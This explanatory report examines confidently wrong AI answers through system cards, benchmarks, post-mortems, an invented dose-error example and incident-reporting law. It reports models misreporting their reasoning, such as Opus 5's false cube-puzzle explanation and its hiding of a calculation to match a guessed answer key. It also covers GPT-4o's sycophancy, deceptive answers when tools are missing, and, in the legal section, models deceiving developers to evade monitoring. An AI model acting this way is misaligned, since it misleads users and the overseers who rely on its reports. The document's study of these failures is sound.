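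Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the last days before a launch because the model and the test settings are still changing. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a score. OpenAI's system card has a dated change log, which is how readers know about the HealthBench correction. Forlini had to reconstruct the changes to the announcement from archived copies.

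OpenAI also reports the best scores it obtained at any reasoning setting, so a person using ChatGPT on a faster setting may get less reliable answers than the published scores suggest.

### Answers that hide a guess

Of these documents, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 has the most direct evidence on confident errors. Anthropic could compare how confident the model sounded in its written reasoning and in its final answer, rather than relying on a benchmark, and this comparison can't be made from a court filing or a screenshot.

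Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training and pick out recurring behaviour. Several Claude models read about 400 of the transcripts in full, and a person examined notable claims directly. The clearest worrying pattern was that Opus 5 stated final answers more confidently than its reasoning justified. Most of these cases involved mathematics.

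In one example, the model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, it wrote that the puzzle looked familiar, that the usual answer was B, and that it would choose B because it couldn't see the pattern clearly. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals correctly aligned, as though it had worked through the folds. A user who asked for an explanation to check the answer would have received a false explanation.

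More rarely, the model settled on one answer in its reasoning and gave another in its reply. When asked to score how likely some code was to compile, it repeatedly reached 0.85 in its reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explanation.

Anthropic found similar behaviour when the model was used inside the company, where fewer than 0.01% of the replies it monitored gave a misleading account of how the model had reached its answer. In one, the model calculated a firm's working capital as $3,300, which wasn't among the answer options. It guessed which option the answer key contained, reported a total of about $3,600, and left out the detailed figures that would have shown a reader that its own calculation disagreed.

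Anthropic calls the number of confident answers given despite uncertainty in training surprising, but doesn't give a rate. Training also differs from ordinary use because it can reward the guessing that Kalai and his co-authors describe. OpenAI also warns in the GPT-5 card that models may learn to sound overconfident, even when their reasoning is uncertain, because this sometimes earns a high reward. The transcripts are good evidence that models give such answers in training, but they can't show how often a lawyer or patient receives one.

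Before release, testers inside and outside Anthropic complained that Opus 5 made overconfident claims, some based on data it had made up, and often withdrew them later. Anthropic also used another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card with internal records. According to this review, the draft understated the company's own measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and then retracting them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and revised the draft, but the published account of the pilot still contains no figures for this behavior. The company therefore seems to have measured something very close to a rate of confident errors in real work, but hasn't published it.

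Anthropic also looked for evidence inside the model, using a tool that translates its internal activity into short descriptions. In conversations that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Opus 5, the descriptions sometimes labeled invented facts as fabrications as the model wrote them. If that holds up, a developer might detect some confident errors that neither the answer nor the written reasoning reveals. But another model produces the descriptions, and they could be wrong too.

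### Tests of overconfidence and honesty

The card includes a test called "Overconfidence". A simulated colleague shows the model a command for an unfamiliar software tool and asks it to do something similar, but the colleague's command wouldn't have worked. The test checks whether the model reads the tool's documentation first or guesses and runs a command that may change the system. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is better, Opus 5 scored close to 5 and beat every earlier Claude model.

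This result doesn't contradict the training review, because the test covers a much narrower situation. The model can look up the right command before it acts, and the test rewards it for doing so. The test doesn't measure how the model words an answer when there is nothing to look up. Anthropic says it plans to develop new ways of measuring overconfidence, which it will need if its current test can no longer show that one good model is better than another.

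Another test checks whether the model warns users about faulty data. Anthropic gives the model a small program and a dataset with a planted flaw, such as missing values, and asks for an analysis. Opus 5 pointed out the flaw every time, as did Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Such warnings are useful to analysts because a model that calculates correctly from bad data can produce a confident error without inventing anything.

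In a third test, a computing job has failed and the machine that most obviously seems to be at fault is healthy. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to leave the healthy machine in service in every case. However, doing nothing is the right decision in every case, so a model that never acted would also score perfectly. Anthropic acknowledges that the older Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos 5 only because it was more hesitant.

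Anthropic also uses MASK, a public test of whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure from a user or from a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions). Opus 5 did slightly worse than two other Claude models and better than the rest. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. A business that deployed such a model could cause confident errors through its own instructions, and its customers would have no way of knowing.

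OpenAI has tested how models respond when they lack something they need. When it removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 responded deceptively to 87% of the questions, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. When OpenAI disabled web search or made it return errors, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. Gpt-5-thinking did less well on questions with no proper answer, recognising only 53% of those it should have declined to answer. In a later test with search unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra, but the card's text doesn't give either model's rate.

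Developers also change their tests from one card to the next, which makes trends hard to follow. An earlier card from Anthropic has separate tests for questions with false premises and for hallucinations in several languages. The honesty section of the Opus 5 card has neither, but it includes tests of overconfidence and careless investigation. New tests are reasonable when the old ones have become too easy, but if a developer stops reporting results on false premises, readers can't tell whether its models still handle them well.

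### Which results outsiders can repeat

Independent researchers can rerun a test if its questions are public and the model is still available. They can't rerun tests that use private conversations, and those tests are the closest to real advice. Publishing the conversations would seriously breach people's privacy, but a developer could let an outside auditor run the tests under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish the number of conversations, the starting error rate and the grading instructions without revealing what anyone wrote.

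| Test | Developer and model | What the result measures | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Share of all questions answered right or wrong | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience, public part | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Right answers minus wrong ones, as a share of all questions | Yes |
| Prompts resembling ChatGPT traffic | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Share of claims with an error; share of responses with a major error | No, the prompts are private |
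| LongFact and FActScore | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Share of claims that are false | Largely, while the grading model is available |
| Medical, legal and financial prompts | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant | Percentage fall in hallucinated claims | No |
| User-flagged conversations | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant | Percentage fall in inaccurate claims | No |
| User-flagged conversations | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Share of responses with any error; share repeating the flagged error | No |
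| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Points out of 100, adjusted for length | Yes, though the choice of grader may matter |
| Internal hallucination benchmark | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | A percentage with no stated denominator | No |
| MASK, public part | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Share of prompts on which the model didn't contradict its stated belief | Yes |
| Unfamiliar software commands | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Score from 1 to 5 | Only by building a similar test |
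| Review of training transcripts | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Examples, with no rate | No |

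## How developers trace and correct a reported error

Release tests can't cover every question, so some faults reach users, and developers hear about them through complaints, outside tests and the press. They then have to reproduce the fault, find its cause, fix it and check that the fix worked. Developers do most of this in private, but they sometimes publish a post-mortem, an account of a fault in a deployed model, its cause and its repair. The two best-known post-mortems, from 2025, are about flattery and malfunctioning servers rather than wrong facts, but they show how developers investigate faults and what their checks can miss.

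### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its later statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledged that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

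The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about each user. OpenAI also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to score replies in training, which already included whether they were correct, safe and helpful. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time to confirm it.

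Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to launch. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, a trial that measures approval is unlikely to show that training has made a model too agreeable. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude suggests that ratings can also fail to show false beliefs.

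By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The most important part of the post-mortem for confident errors is a change to OpenAI's release rules. The company had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress, and they had not directly blocked launches. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It didn't say how many false answers would be too many, so outsiders can't check whether it has kept this promise.

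A written rule wasn't enough to prevent sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published guidelines for its models already had a section on avoiding it.

### Three server faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

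The earliest fault, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A fault in a small share of answers can therefore affect a large share of users. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server, so a user who asked Claude to check a poor answer was likely to get a reply from the same faulty set-up.

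The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into computer code, so users could at least see that something had gone wrong.

The third fault is the most relevant to advice. A model chooses each piece of text from a shortlist of likely candidates, and the software that made the shortlist sometimes left out the most likely one. Anthropic had found a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but removing it exposed a deeper fault.

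Anthropic doesn't report that this fault produced false facts, but it could have. If the most likely next piece of text in an answer about tablets is "eight" and it disappears from the shortlist, the model may write "twelve" and continue in the same assured tone. An engineer who suspected missing knowledge would miss the cause, which is in how the model's text is selected.

Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults were also inconsistent. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the shortlist fault could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

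Privacy rules also slowed the search. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protection is reasonable, but it often kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. A person who reports a wrong dose through the rating button therefore gives the developer evidence it may not otherwise be allowed to see.

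Anthropic changed the routing, withdrew the faulty code and switched to a slightly less efficient but exact way of making the shortlist. It also promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the systems that serve users. On 12 September it told users in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had taken steps against each fault and saw no ongoing issues. According to the post-mortem, the routing repair was not complete until 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and 18 September on Amazon's, so a repair may not have reached a deployer's own service when the developer announces it.

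### Post-mortems from 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, after users had complained for weeks that its programming tool Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The post-mortem attributes this to three changes. The company had reduced the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. A bug then made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Finally, a new instruction told Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more detail.

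Anthropic had tested the length instruction for several weeks without seeing any decline. During the investigation, it ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after launch. A similar instruction could lead a medical chatbot to leave out a warning about a drug interaction to keep its answer short.

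Anthropic took more than a week to trace the cause of the lost reasoning. Two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce inside the company, where some staff were using a different version of the product from the one the public used. Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the public version.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault with a better-documented cause. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI compared groups of users and found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent per response with the setting as without it.

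OpenAI then compared training replies to the same tasks and found that the reward for sounding nerdy tended to score replies higher when they mentioned the creatures. The habit had spread to replies without the Nerdy setting, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's own output as training material. OpenAI retired the setting, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so mentions of goblins returned, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool to suppress them.

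The same methods could help trace a factual error. If wrong doses were much more common among users of one app or one setting, engineers would know where to look for the cause. Counting wrong doses would be hard because a program would need the right dose for each patient, whereas it can find every "goblin" with a simple search.

None of these four post-mortems traces a wrong fact to its cause. Developers publish such explanations more readily for outages, which, unlike most wrong answers, are obvious to everyone they affect. After ChatGPT and other services failed intermittently for about 85 minutes on 25 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a write-up giving the times, effects and cause.

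### Google's health summaries

The closest public case of a correction to health advice has no post-mortem. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries at the top of Google's search results, were giving misleading health information. The feature listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. It also told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what doctors often recommend (Mathur, 2026, *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*).

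Google removed the summaries for two of the liver questions. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’* reports that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), still produced them. Google said it was reviewing those examples, and the summaries had gone when TechCrunch tried such searches shortly afterwards, according to Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries*. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its separate chat feature.

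Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, welcomed the removals but objected that Google was dealing with single search results rather than AI health summaries as a whole. iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information* quotes her as calling this "nit-picking". Her objection is fair if Google only blocked the searches that reporters had tried. Google says it also makes "broad improvements" when summaries lack context, but it doesn't comment on individual removals, so outsiders can't tell what else it changed.

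Google and its critics also disagreed about whether there was an error to correct. Google's clinicians reviewed the examples and concluded that in many instances the information was "not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. Hebditch complained mainly about omissions, such as the lack of a warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal test results.

Later evidence doesn't show whether the repair worked. In July, Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reported that Google's AI search features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence and treated forum posts as comparable to medical institutions. This suggests the wider problem remained, but the tests were about child safety and didn't repeat the liver questions. Menczer's *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) argues that when AI health guidance causes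 harm, no record exists outside the platform. Without one, outsiders can repeat the liver searches but can't find out how many people saw the old answers or what they did next.

### An illustration: a wrong maximum dose

The following example and all its figures are invented. A pharmacist sees a customer's chat with a chatbot and presses the thumbs-down button. The customer had asked how many tablets of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day. The limit on the leaflet is eight, but the chatbot answered twelve and expressed no doubt.

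Developers have described using several of the steps below, including repeating real conversations, changing one thing at a time and withdrawing a faulty version, for other kinds of fault. Their post-mortems don't show them applying the whole sequence to a factual error. The sample sizes, the ranking by severity and the calculations are inferences from ordinary statistical practice.

The investigator saves the whole conversation, the exact model version, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, any information the chatbot had stored about the user, and any web pages it retrieved. If the customer used a pharmacy chain's app, the chain may have to supply some of this. The investigator also asks a pharmacist to confirm the right answer, since the limit can depend on the country, the strength of the tablet and the patient.

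**Repeating the question.** The team sends the conversation to the same system 200 times and gets 12 wrong answers, a rate of 6%. At that rate, an engineer who tried only ten times would have a 54% chance of seeing no errors, and might conclude that the customer had made a mistake.

Because the sample is only 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 10% (the 95% interval). If people ask 5,000 such questions a day, the best estimate is about 300 wrong answers daily, with a range of roughly 175 to 500. That range accounts only for sampling error and assumes that this one conversation is typical of all 5,000, which may be quite wrong.

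Replaying many real conversations would be a better test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this before a launch, by removing the old model's reply from recent conversations and having the new model write another. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how often its models would misbehave in 20 ways, such as lying about their tools, and then compared the predictions with what happened after release. Some predictions were far off, but the typical one was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7.

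The 20 categories covered misaligned behaviour and forbidden content, not factual errors. OpenAI says the method could measure other things, but can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If the chatbot handled 100 million messages a day, the invented dose error would fall below that limit, because 300 wrong answers would be one in about 333,000. The investigator would first have to pick out the conversations about this painkiller, where the error is common.

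The model may never have learned the limit, may have retrieved a bad source, or may be agreeing with something the user said. To find the cause, the team changes one thing at a time and runs each version 200 times.

| Version of the conversation | Wrong answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original, with web search on | 12 |
| Web search switched off | 1 |
| Correct leaflet supplied | 0 |
| User adds that a friend safely takes twelve a day | 58 |

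The model usually gives the right limit without searching, so missing knowledge isn't the main problem. The saved pages confirm this, because in most of the 12 failures the chatbot had found a page about a weaker tablet, for which twelve a day is the correct limit. If the model had made more errors with the search switched off, the team would have suspected gaps in what it had learned. The team should also send the same request to different groups of servers, in case the cause is a fault like Anthropic's.

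The last row shows a separate problem, which is that the model gives the wrong limit 29% of the time when the user mentions the friend. If 500 of the 5,000 daily questions contain a false belief like this, they produce about 145 wrong answers a day. The other 4,500 produce about 270, bringing the total to about 415, well above the first estimate of 300. Correcting the search would leave many of those errors in place.

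When ranking errors, the team should consider how bad the worst likely outcome is, how many people see the answer, and how easily they could notice the mistake. If the same chatbot also gave the wrong closing time for a pharmacy 6,000 times a day, the dose error would still come first, even though it is far less common, because an overdose can cause lasting injury. The 300 wrong answers won't all lead to overdoses, since some people will read the packet and others need only two tablets.

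The post-mortems from OpenAI and Anthropic don't include a ranking like this. Developers could adapt Wu and colleagues' harm ratings for medical advice to produce one. The dispute over Google's liver summaries suggests that raters should judge what a patient would probably do after reading the answer, as well as whether each statement is true.

**Retesting.** After the repair, the team repeats the original conversation 200 times and finds no errors. This is strong evidence of improvement, because a 6% error rate would almost never produce such a result, but it doesn't show that the error has gone. With no failures in *n* independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1.5% here, or 75 wrong answers a day. To lower that limit to five a day, the team would need about 3,000 trials without an error.

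The team also needs to test wordings it didn't use during the repair, and other drugs sold in several strengths. Otherwise it may have corrected only one sentence about one painkiller. Google's first removals, for example, missed the search "lft reference range". The team should add these questions to its permanent release tests, because a later model may already be in training, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI traced the cause of the goblin mentions.

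### Choosing a repair

The team can try several repairs. The post-mortems give some evidence on withdrawal, instructions and retraining, but the entries for filters, retrieval and warnings are mostly inferred.

| Repair | Likely speed | What it covers | Main side effect | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a feature or restore an older version | Hours to days | Everything the feature or version did, or only chosen questions | Removes good answers too | GPT-4o; Google's liver summaries |
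| Change the instructions | Hours | Every conversation that includes them, if the model complies | Can make other answers worse | GPT-4o; goblins in GPT-5.5 |
| Filter the answers | Days | Errors that the filter recognises | Blocks some correct answers | None in the post-mortems |
| Correct the retrieval | Days | Questions that the model answers by searching | May exclude useful pages | OpenAI says it may stop using unreliable sites, but gives no results |
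| Add a warning | Hours to days | Every answer that displays it | People may ignore it, and the wrong answer remains | None in the post-mortems |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Potentially all wordings and related facts | Can change unrelated behaviour | Goblins |

For a dangerous dose, it makes sense to start with a quick fix and replace it later. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, changing the model's instructions on Sunday night and starting to restore the old version on Monday. In the invented case, the team could immediately have the chatbot stop giving its own figure for this painkiller and tell users to follow the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. The team could then make the search check the tablet's strength, and correct the false information the model has learned in the next round of training.

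Restoring an older version returns the developer to a model whose behavior they already know, but it also discards whatever the update had improved. The faulty GPT-4o update included fresher data, so removing it may have brought back some outdated answers. Withdrawing a single answer discards less, but users may still get the same wrong information from another feature.

A filter's value depends on how many correct answers it blocks. Suppose a second program checks all 5,000 daily replies about the painkiller and catches 95% of the 300 wrong ones. If it also blocks 4% of the 4,700 correct ones, it stops 285 errors a day but refuses 188 people who would have received good advice. That is probably worthwhile for questions about overdoses, especially if the chatbot shows the official leaflet instead of just refusing, but it would be harder to justify for questions about closing times. A team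 that counts only the errors it has stopped won't notice these needless refusals, so the retest should include questions that the chatbot used to answer correctly.

Warnings are easy to add, and they may help when the fault is an omission. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Guardian that disclaimers disrupt people's automatic trust in AI health summaries, according to MIT News. A specific warning that normal liver tests don't rule out serious disease would have addressed one of Hebditch's objections. But a general reminder to consult a doctor would not correct the answer "twelve tablets".

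Retraining could do the most good, because a model that learns to question false beliefs about one drug may do the same for others. Its effects are also the hardest to confine. When OpenAI rewarded playful language in one personality, mentions of goblins spread to the others. Similarly, a model rewarded for contradicting users about doses might also contradict a pharmacist who is right.

None of these repairs corrects the answers people have already read. If the fault lasted ten days before anyone reported it, about 3,000 replies had given the wrong limit, and any customers who still believe that twelve tablets are safe would most need a correction. The post-mortems describe public notices and, after the Claude Code faults, a reset of subscribers' usage limits, but no attempt to contact people about particular answers they had received.

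## Who must report a harmful wrong answer, and to whom

A developer can't fix an error it doesn't know about, and the people who do know often have no duty to report it. Whether anyone has that duty depends on the law and on the kind of harm, and three kinds show the differences. A patient may be injured after following a model's wrong advice, as the man who ate sodium bromide may have been. A consultant may deliver a public report with invented sources, as Deloitte did in Australia and Canada. Officials may also make a decision after being given false information, as Birmingham's safety advisory group did when it kept its ban on Maccabi supporters.

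### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a reportable harm more broadly than the American laws on AI do. Its "serious incidents" include any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, "serious harm to a person's health", serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

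The word "indirectly" matters for advice because a wrong answer does damage only when someone acts on it. A serious injury to a patient would therefore meet the definition. A report with invented sources usually wouldn't, because government money wasted on bad research is hardly serious harm to property. A false fact in an official decision would count only if the decision broke a law protecting fundamental rights, for example by discriminating against someone. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, so companies may disagree about borderline cases.

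The duty to report depends on the product as well as the definition. One duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies partly by a list of uses, including deciding who gets public benefits, sorting emergency patients and helping judges research the law. Asking a general chatbot for references, as a consultant might, isn't on the list.

Under the Act's current text, on the European Commission's page *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must report as soon as it finds that the system probably contributed to the incident, and within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. A provider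 that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, the provider must inform the authorities first. Engineers who trace the cause of a wrong dose by changing one thing at a time are therefore better off working on a copy of the system.

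However, Article 73 does not require providers to report most injuries to patients. If the high-risk system is a medical device, the article requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's separate rules on medical devices already cover injuries.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The reporting duty is in Article 73, which belongs to Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed, and it is hard to see which systems a provider could have to report on before they apply. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect stay exempt unless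 their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A benefits office could therefore use an older system for years before anyone had to report its errors under these rules.

The second duty already applies and covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. They must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible corrections, according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article gives no number of days, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for the companies that sign it, including 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health.

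If a leading chatbot's advice seriously injured a patient in France, the chatbot's developer would probably have to report the injury. Only the developer has this duty under this article. The patient may never mention the chatbot, and the article doesn't require a doctor who hears about it to tell anyone.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both require them to report a "critical safety incident". The two definitions are almost identical, as a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. There are four kinds:

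- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

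A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

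A wrong dose doesn't meet the definition, even if the same mistaken answer killed 60 people in 60 conversations, because the model wouldn't have helped to build a weapon, committed murder or escaped anyone's control. Invented references and football matches are even further from it. The laws also wouldn't cover Claude Opus 5's false explanation of how it solved the cube puzzle, because it misled a user about an answer and wasn't an attempt to get around Anthropic's monitoring.

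This is a reasonable scope for laws about catastrophes, but a reader who knows only that both states require AI companies to report safety incidents could easily expect the laws to cover more. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out the high threshold and adds that it is unclear what will happen after a company reports an incident.

California and New York differ more in their deadlines than in their definitions. In California, a developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. In New York, it must tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. In both states, it must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Wiley's *New York Finalizes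 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Injured people can't sue under the New York act.

Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident. Each office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Outsiders won't be able to read any of these reports. CalMatters (2025) explains that people can't obtain California's through public records requests and that even the copies sent to legislators may have trade secrets removed. New York's reports are also exempt from public records requests. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 in California and from 2028 in New York.

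Both laws require developers to publish a way to contact them, which could help someone report a wrong answer, but neither law requires a reply. Both laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. That rule covers a misleading hallucination rate only if the developer uses it to make a claim about such a risk.

### Medical devices in the United States

American medical device rules are closer to what a patient would expect. A manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning, from any source, that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, it must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it recurred. This would include some near misses, such as a dangerous dose that a pharmacist noticed in time.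 None of the AI laws above clearly covers an error that hurt nobody.

Hospitals and nursing homes, too, must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. A doctor's own office has no such duty, though patients get a lot of medical advice there.

All this applies only if the software is a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, lists four conditions, all of which software must meet to be exempt. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and its recommendations must be for health professionals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

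In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Cooley concludes that such software can now qualify for the exemption. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change "a bit confusing", because the guidance still excludes software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive from the exemption, but now allows for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. Software whose advice needs an immediate response, for example within 24 hours, is still a device.

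An assistant that gives a doctor one confident answer may therefore avoid device reporting if the doctor can check its reasons. The protection this offers depends on how well doctors check. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, doctors often gave up a right answer when they thought a source supported the assistant's wrong one. The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, but Cooley complains that it cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute as evidence. Medical trials from the past two years support the FDA's concern and would be better evidence.

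The exemption doesn't cover software for patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to patient software that meets the definition of a device. Whether a chatbot counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment could therefore have legal consequences, although the FDA can also consider how a company promotes its product. If a chatbot isn't a device, a hospital doesn't have to file a device report when it treats someone the chatbot has harmed.

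| Rule | Who reports, to whom and when | Patient seriously injured | Public report with invented sources | Official decision based on a false fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider to national authority; usually within 15 days | For some listed uses; device injuries go through other rules | No, in most cases | If the use is listed and the decision breaches fundamental rights law |
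| EU, models with systemic risk | Developer to the AI Office; without undue delay | Probably | No, in most cases | If the decision breaches fundamental rights law |
| California SB 53 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services; 15 days | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer to the Department of Financial Services; 72 hours | No | No | No |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer to the FDA, usually within 30 days; hospitals also report | If the software is a device | No | No |

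### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They were mainly concerned about chatbots that encourage a vulnerable person's false beliefs, so their letter covers some confident errors but not most of those that reach courts or consultants' clients.

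They asked the companies to let outside experts test models before release and publish the results without the companies' approval. They also wanted the companies to handle these outputs much as they handle security breaches, with published timelines for detecting and responding to them, and to directly notify users exposed to harmful ones. The letter gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes.

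Notifying affected users directly would go well beyond the public announcements in the post-mortems on GPT-4o and Claude. A company could protect users' privacy by putting the notice in the affected chat without staff learning whose chat it was.

The letter couldn't create a new duty, and any promise a company made in reply would be voluntary. But the attorneys general enforce existing state consumer protection laws, and they warned that failing to add safeguards might violate them. They can act before a harm reaches 50 victims.

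### Making the professional responsible

Where the law requires no report, developers and regulators mostly rely on a qualified person to stop the error. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 bar customers from providing tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, requires a qualified person to review output in fields such as law, health care and insurance before it reaches a consumer.

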